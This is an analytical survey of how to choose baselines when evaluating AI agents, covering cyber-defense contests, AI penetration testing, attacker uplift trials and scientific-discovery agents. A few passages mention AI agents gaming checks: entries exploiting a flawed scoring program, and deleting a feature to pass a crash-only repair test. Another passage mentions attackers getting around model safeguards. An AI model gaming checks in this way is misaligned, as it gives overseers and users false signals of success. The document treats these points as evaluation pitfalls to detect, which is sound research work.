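The fourth contest has a larger network and a team of defending agents. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) reran the two learned defenders that other researchers usually compare their own with. KEEP scored −191 and H-MARL Expert scored −131, while an idle defender, which does nothing, scores −6,593. On a normalized scale where the idle defender's score becomes 0 and a raw score of 0 becomes 1, KEEP gets 0.97 and H-MARL Expert gets 0.98. Both are far better than doing nothing, but the idle defender scores so low that the scale hardly separates them.

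Comparing the two defenders directly shows a clearer difference, but it may not be a difference in skill at stopping intruders. In runs with matched starting conditions, H-MARL led by 51 points, about 40 of which came from a one-point penalty for each restoration that the contest's published reward tables don't list. Both defenders also lost about six times as many points against a harsher scripted attacker that the researchers designed, so a defender's score means little unless the evaluator names the attacker.

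Rice and colleagues also found an easy mistake to make when writing a scripted baseline. If an agent receives a command while it is still carrying out an earlier one, the simulator discards the new command without an error message, but still deducts a point if that command was to restore a machine. The observations described in the contest's documentation don't show whether an agent is busy. KEEP and H-MARL get this information another way and wait until the agent is free. KEEP usually loses about 190 points per run, and it lost another 100 when the researchers switched off this check.

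The same fault distorted a comparison between two of their hand-written defenders. The one that set up decoys trailed the other by 244 points when the simulator could discard commands, but by only 41 when commands waited until the agents were free. A script written from the documentation could therefore lose to a learned agent for reasons unrelated to its strategy.

### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

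For real systems, the natural baseline is the people who test them now. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared ten professionals with several agents at finding flaws in a university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. Each professional worked for up to ten hours. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, uses one model to supervise others that pursue different leads at once. It ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted in the comparison.

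Each valid finding earned

score = detection difficulty + exploit difficulty + severity weight

with the severity weight ranging from 1 to 8. If someone confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, the formula subtracted a fifth of the exploit difficulty instead of adding all of it.

| Contestant | Valid findings / submitted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 / 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 / 11 | 95.2 |
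| Second-best professional | 8 / 8 | 90.0 |
| Median of the ten professionals | | 59.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 / 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 / 7 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 / 5 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. That version cost $59 an hour, almost the same as an average American tester's salary. The abstract's figure of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, is for a different version, which used only GPT-5 and came seventh.

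Neither figure covers the full cost. The salary leaves out an employer's overheads, and the participants received $2,000, or about $200 an hour. The agent's figure covers only model fees, although a member of the research team watched the agents at all times. Paying someone $60 an hour to do this would double the cost of the better version.

The scoring rule also affected the ranking. Based on the published list of findings, if confirmed but unexploited flaws had earned full credit, the professional in fourth place would have come first with about 153 points, and ARTEMIS third. The formula also doesn't penalize false reports, although somebody has to check them. Five of the eleven reports from the cheaper version of ARTEMIS were invalid, including a duplicate. Still, the better version comes second or third whether ranked by severity, difficulty or number of valid findings, so its strong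 result doesn't depend on one choice of weights.

Comparing agents that use the same model shows what ARTEMIS's design added. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6 percent and the simpler CyAgent solved 45.9 percent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university's network, ARTEMIS's score was nearly three times CyAgent's. Its extra planning and note-taking seem to matter more when an agent has to keep track of thousands of machines.

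### Who the researchers hired, and for how long

The professionals' scores ranged from 25 to 111, so the claim that ARTEMIS beat nine out of ten depends heavily on who took part. Against only the four strongest, ARTEMIS would still have come second, but it would have beaten three out of four. Without the top scorer, it would have come first. That person had also studied the public part of the network before receiving a machine to work from, which gave them a head start.

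All ten were professionals whom the researchers found through referrals and security organizations, and several had discovered serious flaws in widely used software. By contrast, the human baseline in *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) came from 80 software and IT workers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, who defended a simulated network for 40 rounds. An agent that outperformed these workers, who had little preparation, might still do worse than a company's security team.

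A firm can also hire more than one tester. Together, the ten professionals found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two people noticed. ARTEMIS found nine. This comparison is unfair to the agent because the group had up to 100 working hours, but it shows that a team is a much stronger baseline than its typical member. To compare fairly, an evaluator could run the agent ten times and pool the results.

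Ten hours is short for this work, which usually takes one or two weeks. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while the people kept reporting flaws throughout. A longer test would probably have widened the people's lead over those two agents. It is harder to guess how ARTEMIS would have done, since it can keep working for much longer.

All these models are from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current agents. Running a new model on the same network would not show how it compares, because the university has fixed the flaws. Researchers who want to reuse an expensive human baseline need to keep a copy of the system as it was when the humans tested it, which Lin and colleagues plan to do in future.

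### Scanners and fuzzers

Many organizations already use automatic tools such as scanners, which check machines for known weaknesses, and fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. No scanner competed against ARTEMIS, but the difficulty scores give an idea of how one might have done. On the scale Lin and colleagues used, a detection difficulty of 2 means a scanner can detect the flaw. Four of ARTEMIS's nine valid findings have this score, as do all four findings by CyAgent with GPT-5.

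The university already scanned its network every month, yet these flaws were still there. Either the scans had missed them or nobody had acted on the results. An agent would help in the first case, but in the second the university would gain more from faster repairs than from another list of flaws.

An evaluator who uses a fuzzer as the baseline should give it the same computing budget as the agent and count distinct flaws, since a single flaw can cause thousands of crashes. The evaluator should also measure how much their findings overlap. If a fuzzer finds 20 flaws and an agent finds 15, including 9 that the fuzzer also found, a firm that can use only one of them would find five fewer flaws with the agent. A firm that uses both would find six more than with the fuzzer alone.

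By 2024, language models had already extended the coverage of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, according to earlier work mentioned in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The right baseline for a new agent may therefore be a fuzzer that already uses a language model.

Repair tasks need their own null strategy, such as deleting the faulty feature. Deletion stops the crash, so a test that only checks for the crash would accept it as a repair. The evaluator should also check that the program still works as intended, and compare the agent with the staff who would otherwise write the fix.

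### What AI adds for an attacker

A model that finds flaws better than a scanner could help both defenders and attackers. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating how much a model that anyone can download adds to the danger. The analyst names the threat and the attackers, describes the risk without the model, describes the existing defenses, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. Only one of the seven earlier studies they examined had completed all six steps.

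In the researchers' cybersecurity example, attackers already had fuzzers and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used downloadable models to automate the search for flaws, so they judged the added risk to be low. That was reasonable in February 2024, but both the models and attackers' other tools have changed since.

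Trials with people measure the added risk more directly. In a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues randomly assigned 157 people to attempt security challenges with or without AI models from 2025 (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). On the easiest sequence of tasks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the study's estimates were not statistically significant.

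Almost nobody in either group finished the harder sequences, so the difference in completion rates can't show whether AI helped people make partial progress. Novices gained most on the first questions in each sequence, which a count of completed sequences would miss. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, so the trial measured what models with safeguards add. An attacker who could get around the safeguards might gain more.

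The effect of skill may also run in the opposite direction. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a security contest with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that didn't. Experienced teams did better with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because the teams probably chose whether to use AI, and the figures come from Hack The Box, which published the results. But it is another reason to report the added risk separately for each kind of attacker.

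The trial's results soon went out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run programs by itself, with models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the total cost was less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck. They didn't recruit new novices, so this was a test of the agent and not another uplift trial. But the earlier participants had mostly failed at the harder challenges with eight hours and a chatbot, which makes a large gain for novices very likely.

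### Test networks that nobody defends

Sperisen and colleagues' challenges had no defender who could notice an attack and respond. Ondřej and colleagues also switched off the defender's ability to block connections. At the university, IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have stopped. Testing without an active opponent makes any attacker or defender look more capable than it is.

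Testing without an alert defender may favor some agents and human testers more than others. The random agent used 98 of its 100 steps on average, which would have given a defender plenty of time to notice it. ARTEMIS ran up to eight helpers at once, which might also attract attention. A careful human tester who makes fewer attempts could therefore do better relative to the agents against an alert defender than the published ranking suggests. The studies didn't test this, so nobody knows how much better.

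Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, although this costs more and makes the result depend on the defenders' skill. The evaluator can reduce this dependence by having the same defenders face both the agent and the baseline, without telling them which is which. The defenders should also have the AI tools that real defenders use. Otherwise the test measures how much AI helps attackers but not how much it helps defenders.

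### Fixed and moving baselines

If attackers can already use last year's AI, a new model may add little, even though AI as a whole has added a great deal. Suppose 5 percent of novices can complete an attack with ordinary tools, 40 percent with last year's model and 45 percent with the new one. The new model's result is 5 points above a baseline that is updated as AI improves, but 40 points above one fixed before AI. A developer who reports only the 5-point gain hides most of the change since then.

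The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes this as a choice that developers make when they set their risk thresholds. The moving baseline can change quickly. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the AI Security Institute found the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubling in 4.7 months. At that rate, a model released every three months would handle tasks 56 percent longer than its predecessor could, but after two years the tasks would be about 34 times as long. Task length isn't the same as risk, but the example shows how comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large total increase.

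Williams and colleagues warn that safety standards could also erode suddenly if one company lowers its safeguards and many others follow. Withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already available, but this applies only to a single release and is no reason to ignore the total harm from all releases.

Developers should therefore report both figures. The moving one informs the decision about their next model, and the fixed one shows whether the accumulated risk calls for stronger defenses or limits on all companies. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use and recommended that they state it.

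The fixed baseline is becoming harder to measure. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which covers chemical and biological tests, notes that search engines now include AI, so a group limited to internet search may get AI help anyway. Participants may also use a chatbot at home, especially if the study pays a bonus for success. Researchers can avoid some of this by keeping results from earlier groups and giving new models the same tasks, as Sperisen and colleagues did. But once an agent solves every task, the old tasks can't measure further improvement. The evaluator then needs harder tasks and a new group of people to attempt them without AI.

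## Choosing baselines for scientific agents

A scientific agent proposes an experiment, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next experiment. The experiment can be a chemical reaction, a training run for a small AI model, or a program that a computer scores. The baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest, are random experiments, a good default setting, a classical optimizer, repeated sampling from the agent's own model, and human researchers. An agent that easily beats random experiments may not beat any of the other baselines.

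### Random experiments

Random search is harder to beat than its name suggests. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed laboratories in which a program chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. Random sampling was the most common reference in these studies, and a formula describes how well it does:

F(yₙ)ⁿ = 1/2

Here F(y) is the share of all possible experiments that give a result of y or less, and yₙ is the result that the best of n random experiments has an even chance of beating. The best of 10 random experiments has an even chance of being in the top 7 percent of all possible experiments, and the best of 100 has an even chance of being in the top 0.7 percent.

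Agents can still do better than random search. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analyzed 10,469 experiments in which two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, designed systems for recognizing collisions in dashcam videos. After 50 experiments, the agents' best system had an average precision (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for designs drawn at random. After 100 experiments, the agents' lead had halved because random search had reached 0.975 while they remained at 0.985.

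Much of that lead may come from the choice of video model. The 100 best systems all used the same one of the six available. A random policy would pick it about eight times in 50 experiments, while an agent with prior knowledge that it is good can use it every time. Random search restricted to that video model would be a harder baseline to beat and would show what else the agents contributed. The exact size of the lead is also uncertain, because the paper gives the project's best score as 0.9245, which can't be on the same scale as the other figures.

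A matched random policy gives a stricter test. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, had Claude Opus 5 try to improve a program that predicts how well variants of a protein work. In each of six rounds, the model could edit the program and change the rule for choosing the next 96 variants to measure. The matched policy made random edits of about the same size. Across 36 sets of existing measurements, the program ranked variants no better with the model's edits than with the random ones. The difference was −0.008, with a 95 percent interval from −0.034 to +0.018.

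The model did better on a secondary measure, the program's ability to pick out the best variants, where it scored 0.391 and the random edits scored 0.359. But a standard rule that favors variants with high or uncertain predictions scored 0.383 with no edits. The model's lead over this slightly stronger baseline is 0.008, a quarter of its lead over the random edits.

### A good default setting

Many agents get credit for the quality of a starting setting that a person chose. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, studied a language model that suggests hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training a model. On eight standard data sets, the language model's first setting reached an average accuracy of 88.7 percent in cross-validation, which tests a model on parts of the data held out from its training. Random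 search began at 83.7 percent, and two classical optimizers began at under 87 percent.

The program tested its first setting, an ordinary default, before it called the language model. Its head start therefore did not come from the model's knowledge, which earlier work had credited for such head starts. The model's suggestions added only 0.40 points over the next 11 evaluations, and nothing on the held-out test data.

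Giving random search the same default removed the advantage. The advisor led by 0.20 points after two evaluations but had lost its lead by five, and random search was 0.37 points ahead after 12. An evaluator should therefore give the baseline the agent's starting point and report how well that starting point does by itself.

A default isn't enough as the only baseline, though. On the vehicle recognition data set, the default scored 73.5 percent and the advisor 73.3, while random search with 40 evaluations reached 82.4. The advisor kept suggesting reasonable settings close to where it began. On the other seven data sets, the default, the advisor and the best optimizers scored so close together that the tasks could hardly have distinguished a good advisor from a poor one.

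### Classical optimizers

Classical optimizers choose the next experiment based on earlier results, without using a language model. TPE estimates which settings tend to produce good results and samples more of them. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, which it keeps moving and reshaping toward the best ones. Both are free and have been used for years, so they are current practice for many jobs that developers now give to agents.

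*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on *autoresearch*, a task in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. Each trial trained the model for five minutes, and every method got 24 hours of training time in each of three runs. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better.

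| Method | Best score, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.991 |
| Agent adjusting 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing the code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| Agent editing the code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 |
| Hybrid, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The agent that could only adjust settings barely improved on the default and lost to random search. Two other language-model methods could see which earlier trials had failed, but they still ran out of memory in 48 and 61 percent of trials, about as often as random search, compared with 11 percent for TPE.

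Ferreira and colleagues conclude that classical methods beat pure language-model agents. Their results clearly show this for the smaller model but not for Opus 4.6, which beat CMA-ES on average and trailed TPE by 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between runs for either method. The comparison favors the agents by leaving out the time that the language models spent thinking. It also favors the optimizers, because a person had to set a sensible range for each of the 14 settings, while the code-editing agent needed no list of settings and ranges.

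The hybrid did best. It runs CMA-ES, but in 30 percent of trials it shows a language model the optimizer's internal state and lets the model replace the proposed settings. With the smaller model, the hybrid's lead over TPE is too small to be meaningful. With Opus 4.6, the lead is 0.0029, which is larger than the variation between runs, but there were only three runs.

Zeng and Luo found that a similar division of labor helped in the protein task. When the standard rule chose the measurements and Opus 5 only edited the program, the score for finding the best variants rose from 0.383 to 0.406. A laboratory that already has an optimizer should therefore test whether adding a language model improves the optimizer, not only whether the model can replace it.

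### Repeated sampling from the same model

Repeated sampling is like the retry baseline for programming agents, but it always asks the same model many times and keeps the best answer. It is an important baseline for code evolution, in which a system gives earlier programs back to a language model and asks for better ones.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two versions:

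- Random sampling requests many programs with the same prompt and keeps the best.
- Sequential sampling requests a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, and requests another batch. It repeats this for a few generations.

Neither random sampling nor sequential sampling favors high-scoring programs when selecting what to show the model. The researchers compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source code-evolution system, on nine mathematical problems, using Gemini 2.5 models and giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six.

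Random sampling won two problems, tied two and lost five, while sequential sampling won four, tied two and lost three. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem. These results show that its extra machinery brought no clear benefit, but not that it did harm.

How people set up the problem mattered more. In one problem, the goal is to find the lowest bound in a mathematical inequality. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's code-evolution system, had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods matched it. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same budget. The reformulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, roughly twenty times as much as the search had. Prompts can have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result for packing circles into a square in all three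 runs with expert hints, but in only one with a plain prompt. If the agent gets the better formulation or the hints and the baseline doesn't, the comparison measures the work of the people who wrote them.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a much larger study, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, which compared 30 search procedures on 12 combinations of model and problem, using over 3.1 million model responses. Their baseline generates several changes to the best program so far, keeps the best result, and repeats. They ran it 30 or 100 times per combination to measure how much its results vary by chance, and ran each of the other procedures five times on the same budget.

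No procedure was reliably better across the combinations, and the full version of OpenEvolve, a popular system, generally did worse than simpler ones. The repeated baseline runs matter because 30 procedures and 12 combinations allow 360 comparisons, and at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 18 would look like wins even if no procedure had any advantage. The researchers did get better results by starting several procedures at once and moving computation away from those with poor early scores.

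An agent can produce something useful even if its design adds nothing. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built an agent that states a hypothesis, predicts the result, writes and tests code, and compares the result with the prediction. The agent wrote a program for finding recurring patterns in DNA that scored 0.842 on a benchmark, compared with 0.803 for the standard tool. Smith then removed parts of the agent in a preregistered experiment. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat one-shot requests to the same model. The full version did worse than those requests and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version gave the model only the problem, the interface and its last attempt. Biologists therefore have good reason to use the program, even though developers have little reason to copy the full agent.

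### An agent that runs its own search

These results may not hold for stronger models with more freedom. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent decide which past attempts to consult, write its own tools, and test ideas before submitting them. On 11 tasks in mathematics and computer systems, it beat four other frameworks on seven and tied with the best of them on four. Every framework used Claude Opus 4.6.

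Each framework could submit at most 100 programs per task, but this cap didn't equalize their budgets, because AgentDiscover's agent can run many private experiments before each submission. AgentDiscover also won when the researchers matched spending. In a task to speed up a program for a simulated processor, it got the program down to 1,016 cycles for $25, while the best rival got it down to 1,098 for $118.

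Each result comes from a single run, and the main comparisons don't include plain repeated sampling. Two of the four rivals were ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, which simple baselines had matched or beaten in the earlier studies. Beating them therefore doesn't prove that the agent would beat repeated sampling, although its lead on the processor task was large. On a signal-processing task, the agent's lead over the best rival fell from 0.103 to 0.016 after the researchers fixed a flaw in the scoring program that had let entries score well without solving the problem.

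### Human researchers and the acceleration factor

People aren't always the strongest baseline. In one study that Adesiji and colleagues describe, 50 expert chemists and a classical optimizer tried to increase the yield of a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15 percent higher over the first five experiments, but the optimizer had overtaken them by the fifteenth. In another study of battery electrolytes, random search needed fewer experiments than a human.

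How much time people get also matters, as in RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on AI research. Farahbakhsh and colleagues used the official tests to score AgentDiscover's programs on five past programming contests, and the programs would have come first in all five. If the ranking includes programs that people submitted after the contests ended, AgentDiscover's still come first in two contests but fall to third in two others and fifth in one.

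Laboratories often express an agent's lead as an acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference needs / experiments the agent needs

where both have to reach the same target. Adesiji and colleagues list 33 published values, from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. They summarize this as six times faster than random sampling, but only 19 of the values use random sampling as the reference, and the median of those is 5. Six values use a grid or a similar evenly spread set of experiments, and their median is about 35. The studies cover different problems, so this gap doesn't prove that grids are a weak reference, but it makes a single median hard to interpret.

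On any one problem, an agent's speedup factor falls in proportion as the reference method improves. One of the studies tested three optimizers on designing tough structures and found that they were 2, 4 and 8 times as fast as random search. If random search needs 160 experiments, the best of the three needs 20. A new agent that also needs 20 would have a factor of 8 over random search but only 1 over that optimizer.

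| Reference | Experiments it needs | Agent's acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 160 | 8 |
| Slowest optimizer | 80 | 4 |
| Middle optimizer | 40 | 2 |
| Fastest optimizer | 20 | 1 |
| A hypothetical expert | 16 | 0.8 |

The developer could truthfully advertise the agent as eight times faster than random search. A laboratory that already uses the fastest optimizer would gain nothing by switching to the agent, and one that employs the expert would need more experiments than before.

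The measured speedup also depends on the target. In another study of tough structures, an optimizer was 18 times as fast as a grid search at reaching the grid search's best result, but 56 times as fast at reaching its own best result. Yet after equal numbers of experiments, the optimizer's best structure was at most about 1.2 times as good as the grid search's. An evaluator should choose the target beforehand and report both the speedup and the improvement in the result.

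### Shuffled results

An agent can beat all these baselines without learning anything from its experiments, because its model's training data may already include information about the genes or materials it is testing. To check for this, an evaluator can run the same agent with shuffled results, pairing each experiment with the outcome of a different one. An agent that does just as well with shuffled results isn't benefiting from the real ones.

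Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, did this with an agent that looks for genes that strongly affect a cell when scientists switch them off. Each of the five data sets covers over 18,000 genes, from which the agent picks 128 per round for five rounds. The table shows how many genes with strong effects the agent found using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column shows the calculated average for 640 random picks from 18,000 genes.

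| Data set | Real results | Shuffled results | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 23 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 | 33 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 | 34 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 | 33 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 | 33 |

Shuffling the results made almost no difference, but this is informative only where the agent beat random picks. On IFNG, the agent found more than twice as many genes as chance would, whether the results were real or shuffled, so its success almost certainly came from the model's prior knowledge. On the Sanchez data, it did no better than chance, so it had no advantage for shuffling to remove. Agents based on two small open models were close to chance on most of the data sets, so little can be learned from their shuffled runs either.

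The paper also concludes that classical methods consistently beat the agents, but its gene table compares those methods only with the agents based on small models. The Claude agent found more genes than the simpler of the two classical methods on four of the five data sets.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and evidence from newer ones is mixed. With Opus 5, Zeng and Luo found no detectable difference between repeated feedback and a single recommendation in the first round. On a stem-cell task, *FGSS-BO* (2026) shuffled the results that guide its language model's hypotheses but left real results in other parts of the system. Real results led to a slightly better final outcome and shuffled ones to faster early progress, but with six runs of each, both differences could easily be due to chance.

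To test whether past results help, Farahbakhsh and colleagues copied a search partway through and gave the copy advice from a second agent that had studied the record of earlier sessions. The copy beat the previous best score within two attempts in 73 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent without advice. But the adviser ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the searcher on the much weaker Haiku 4.5, so the benefit may have come from the stronger model's own ideas rather than the record. Testing advice based on a shuffled record would distinguish these explanations.

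Shuffled text used as a baseline should resemble the original in everything except its accuracy. *MetaShare* (2026) describes a control for an agent that reads descriptions of its past failures. The control swaps these descriptions among the failures, which keeps the number of entries and their typical length the same. If the evaluator deleted the descriptions instead, a drop in performance might come from the shorter prompt.

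Shuffled results can also mislead an agent that trusts them. If an agent finds 60 genes with real results, 50 with no results and 30 with shuffled results, real feedback adds 10 genes, but comparing only with the shuffled run would put the gain at 30. An evaluator who wants to know how much feedback helps therefore also needs to run the agent without any feedback.

### Testing the test with scripted scientists

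Baselines can also show whether a scientific test measures what its designers intended. Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) used scripted policies this way in *SciResearch-Eval* before testing any AI model. In the benchmark, an agent heats a simulated sample, can design four more experiments, and must report properties such as how well the material conducts heat. It also receives a simulator for interpreting the measurements, but the simulator may be too coarse or lack some of the physics.

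For each property, the agent reports a range that it is 95 percent sure contains the true value. The score, on a logarithmic scale, is

score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which it misses the truth

so lower is better. If the true value is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025 and a vague range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60. A confident but wrong range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66.

The designers required an oracle that knew the true model to beat a careful script, and the careful script to beat a naive one that trusts every fit. On the main set of tasks, the oracle scored 0.009, the careful script 0.018 and the naive script 1.54, where lower is better. If the naive script had done as well as the careful one, the test could not have detected good scientific judgment. The careful script's score shows that these tasks can be solved without knowing the true model.

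Other scripts took deliberate shortcuts. One always rejected the simulator and was supposed to fail on control tasks where nothing was wrong. Another fixed the simulator's coarseness and then trusted it. As the designers intended, that script scored 0.023 when coarseness was the only problem but 1.884 when physics was missing too. Every check passed, and a similar one would have exposed the flaw in the airline test, where an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the tasks.

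These checks cover only the shortcuts that the designers thought of. The published script scores also come from development tasks, while the models were tested on new ones, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The scripts would become ordinary baselines if they were run on the new tasks.

When the simulator lacked real physics, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.020 and GPT-6 Astra 0.037 at their default settings (lower is better), while the other seven models scored between 0.75 and 2.07. Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 0.77 to 0.028 at a higher reasoning setting, so a ranking at default settings partly reflects how much reasoning each company chose as the default. Weston and colleagues collected no human baseline. They have released an interface for people, but it shows plots, whereas the agents get summaries of the data, so a fair comparison would need to account for that difference.

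### Open problems that AI has solved

In late 2026, AI systems solved several mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The record of failed attempts is the human baseline for such a problem, so no control group of mathematicians is needed. A correct proof is an achievement regardless of how it came about. But the strength of the baseline depends on how much effort people put into the problem, so a bound that two people once tried to improve is a much weaker baseline than a famous conjecture.

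A solved problem doesn't reveal how much of the credit belongs to the model, the search procedure or the amount of computation. Gideoni and colleagues point out that a discovery doesn't imply that the method behind it was a good one. They cite later work in which a very simple procedure was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems. Separating the three contributions takes three comparisons, each with everything else matched:

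- For the search procedure, the baseline is repeated sampling from the same model.
- For the model, it is an older model with the same procedure.
- For computation, it is the same system on a smaller budget.

One success can't show that an agent works better than repeatedly asking the underlying model. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of finding a certain proof each time someone asks. It would find the proof at least once in ten requests 18 percent of the time, and at least once in 200 requests 98 percent of the time. A laboratory that succeeded with an elaborate agent after a similar amount of computation might have succeeded just as easily by repeating the request.

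The comparison therefore needs many problems, including those the agent failed to solve. It also needs models that haven't seen the solutions. Once a proof is public, later models may learn it in training, and any model with internet access can look it up, so the laboratory should keep the original model and run the baselines offline.

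## Running the baseline and reporting the difference

After choosing a baseline, an evaluator still has to find out what result it would have produced and work out how much of the gap between that result and the agent's is due to luck. Both tasks are fairly easy in a simulator and much harder in a shop that is already open.

### Finding out what the baseline would have done

The easiest method is to replay recorded data, as the trading studies did with past prices. This assumes that the data would have been the same under any policy. A replay can allow for small departures from that assumption. For instance, Wang's stock backtest adds a cost to each order equal to the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily trading volume. If a stock moves 2 percent on a typical day, an order for 1 percent of the volume costs an extra 0.2 percent. But the next day's price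 is still the recorded one, so the correction covers what the agent pays but not how other traders would respond.

A simulator can respond to the baseline's actions, so the evaluator can start the agent and the baseline from the same saved state in two copies and run both. This assumes that the simulator reacts realistically to both policies, including to actions that only one of them takes. In Vending-Bench, a language model supplies three numbers for each product (a usual price, usual daily sales, and how strongly sales respond to price), and a formula adjusts sales for the weekday, month and weather. A baseline that charges triple the usual price relies on the formula at prices the agent may never have charged. The two copies should also use the same three numbers for each product, because otherwise customers in one copy may like cola more than customers in the other.

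With a live system, an evaluator can assign work at random. A firm could, for example, randomly send each customer request to the agent or to a clerk. The two groups of requests then differ only by luck and by who handled them. This comparison assumes that the handling of one request doesn't affect another. If customers annoyed by the agent call again and reach a clerk, the agent's mistakes make the clerk's results worse. Randomly assigning whole customers or whole branches is safer, because repeat calls then go to the agent if it handled the first call, and to a clerk if a clerk did.

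A chain that wants the agent in all twelve of its shops can still introduce it in random order, say three shops a month, and use the shops that are still waiting as the baseline. Suppose average weekly sales rise from 100 to 112 in the shops with the agent, and from 100 to 107 in the others. The estimated effect is 12 − 7 = 5. This estimate assumes that sales in both groups would have risen equally without the agent, and that waiting for the agent doesn't itself affect sales. The medical trials with waiting lists give some reason to doubt the second assumption.

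If only one shop has the agent, the evaluator can build a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other shops that closely tracked this one before the agent arrived. Suppose 60 percent of shop A's sales plus 40 percent of shop B's matched its sales well for two years. If A now sells 90 and B sells 110, the mix predicts 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 110 = 98. If the shop with the agent sells 103, the estimated effect is again 5. This assumes that the old relationship would have continued without the agent, that nothing else happened to the shop at the same time, and that the agent didn't take its extra customers from A or B. To judge whether 5 is large, the evaluator can repeat the calculation for shops that never had an agent. If gaps of 5 are common among them, the result is weak evidence that the agent affected sales.

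A new business, such as the ones AI models started for Andon Labs, has no past results to compare against. To find out whether a person would have done better with the same idea and money, someone would have to give both to several people and let them try.

### When shared luck helps

Suppose A is the agent's result and B is the baseline's. The variance of their difference, a measure of how much it changes from run to run, is

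Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

where Cov(A, B), the covariance, is positive if the two results tend to rise and fall together. Suppose both results have a standard deviation of 100. If they are unrelated, the difference has a standard deviation of 141. With a correlation of 0.8 it falls to 63, and with a correlation of −0.5 it grows to 173.

Evaluators try to create a positive covariance by sharing random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so two runs with the same seed can get the same weather and customers. This helps if the same weather benefits both policies. If the agent has stocked ice cream and the script has stocked hot soup, a heat wave pushes their results in opposite directions, so sharing the weather makes the comparison noisier than using separate weather would.

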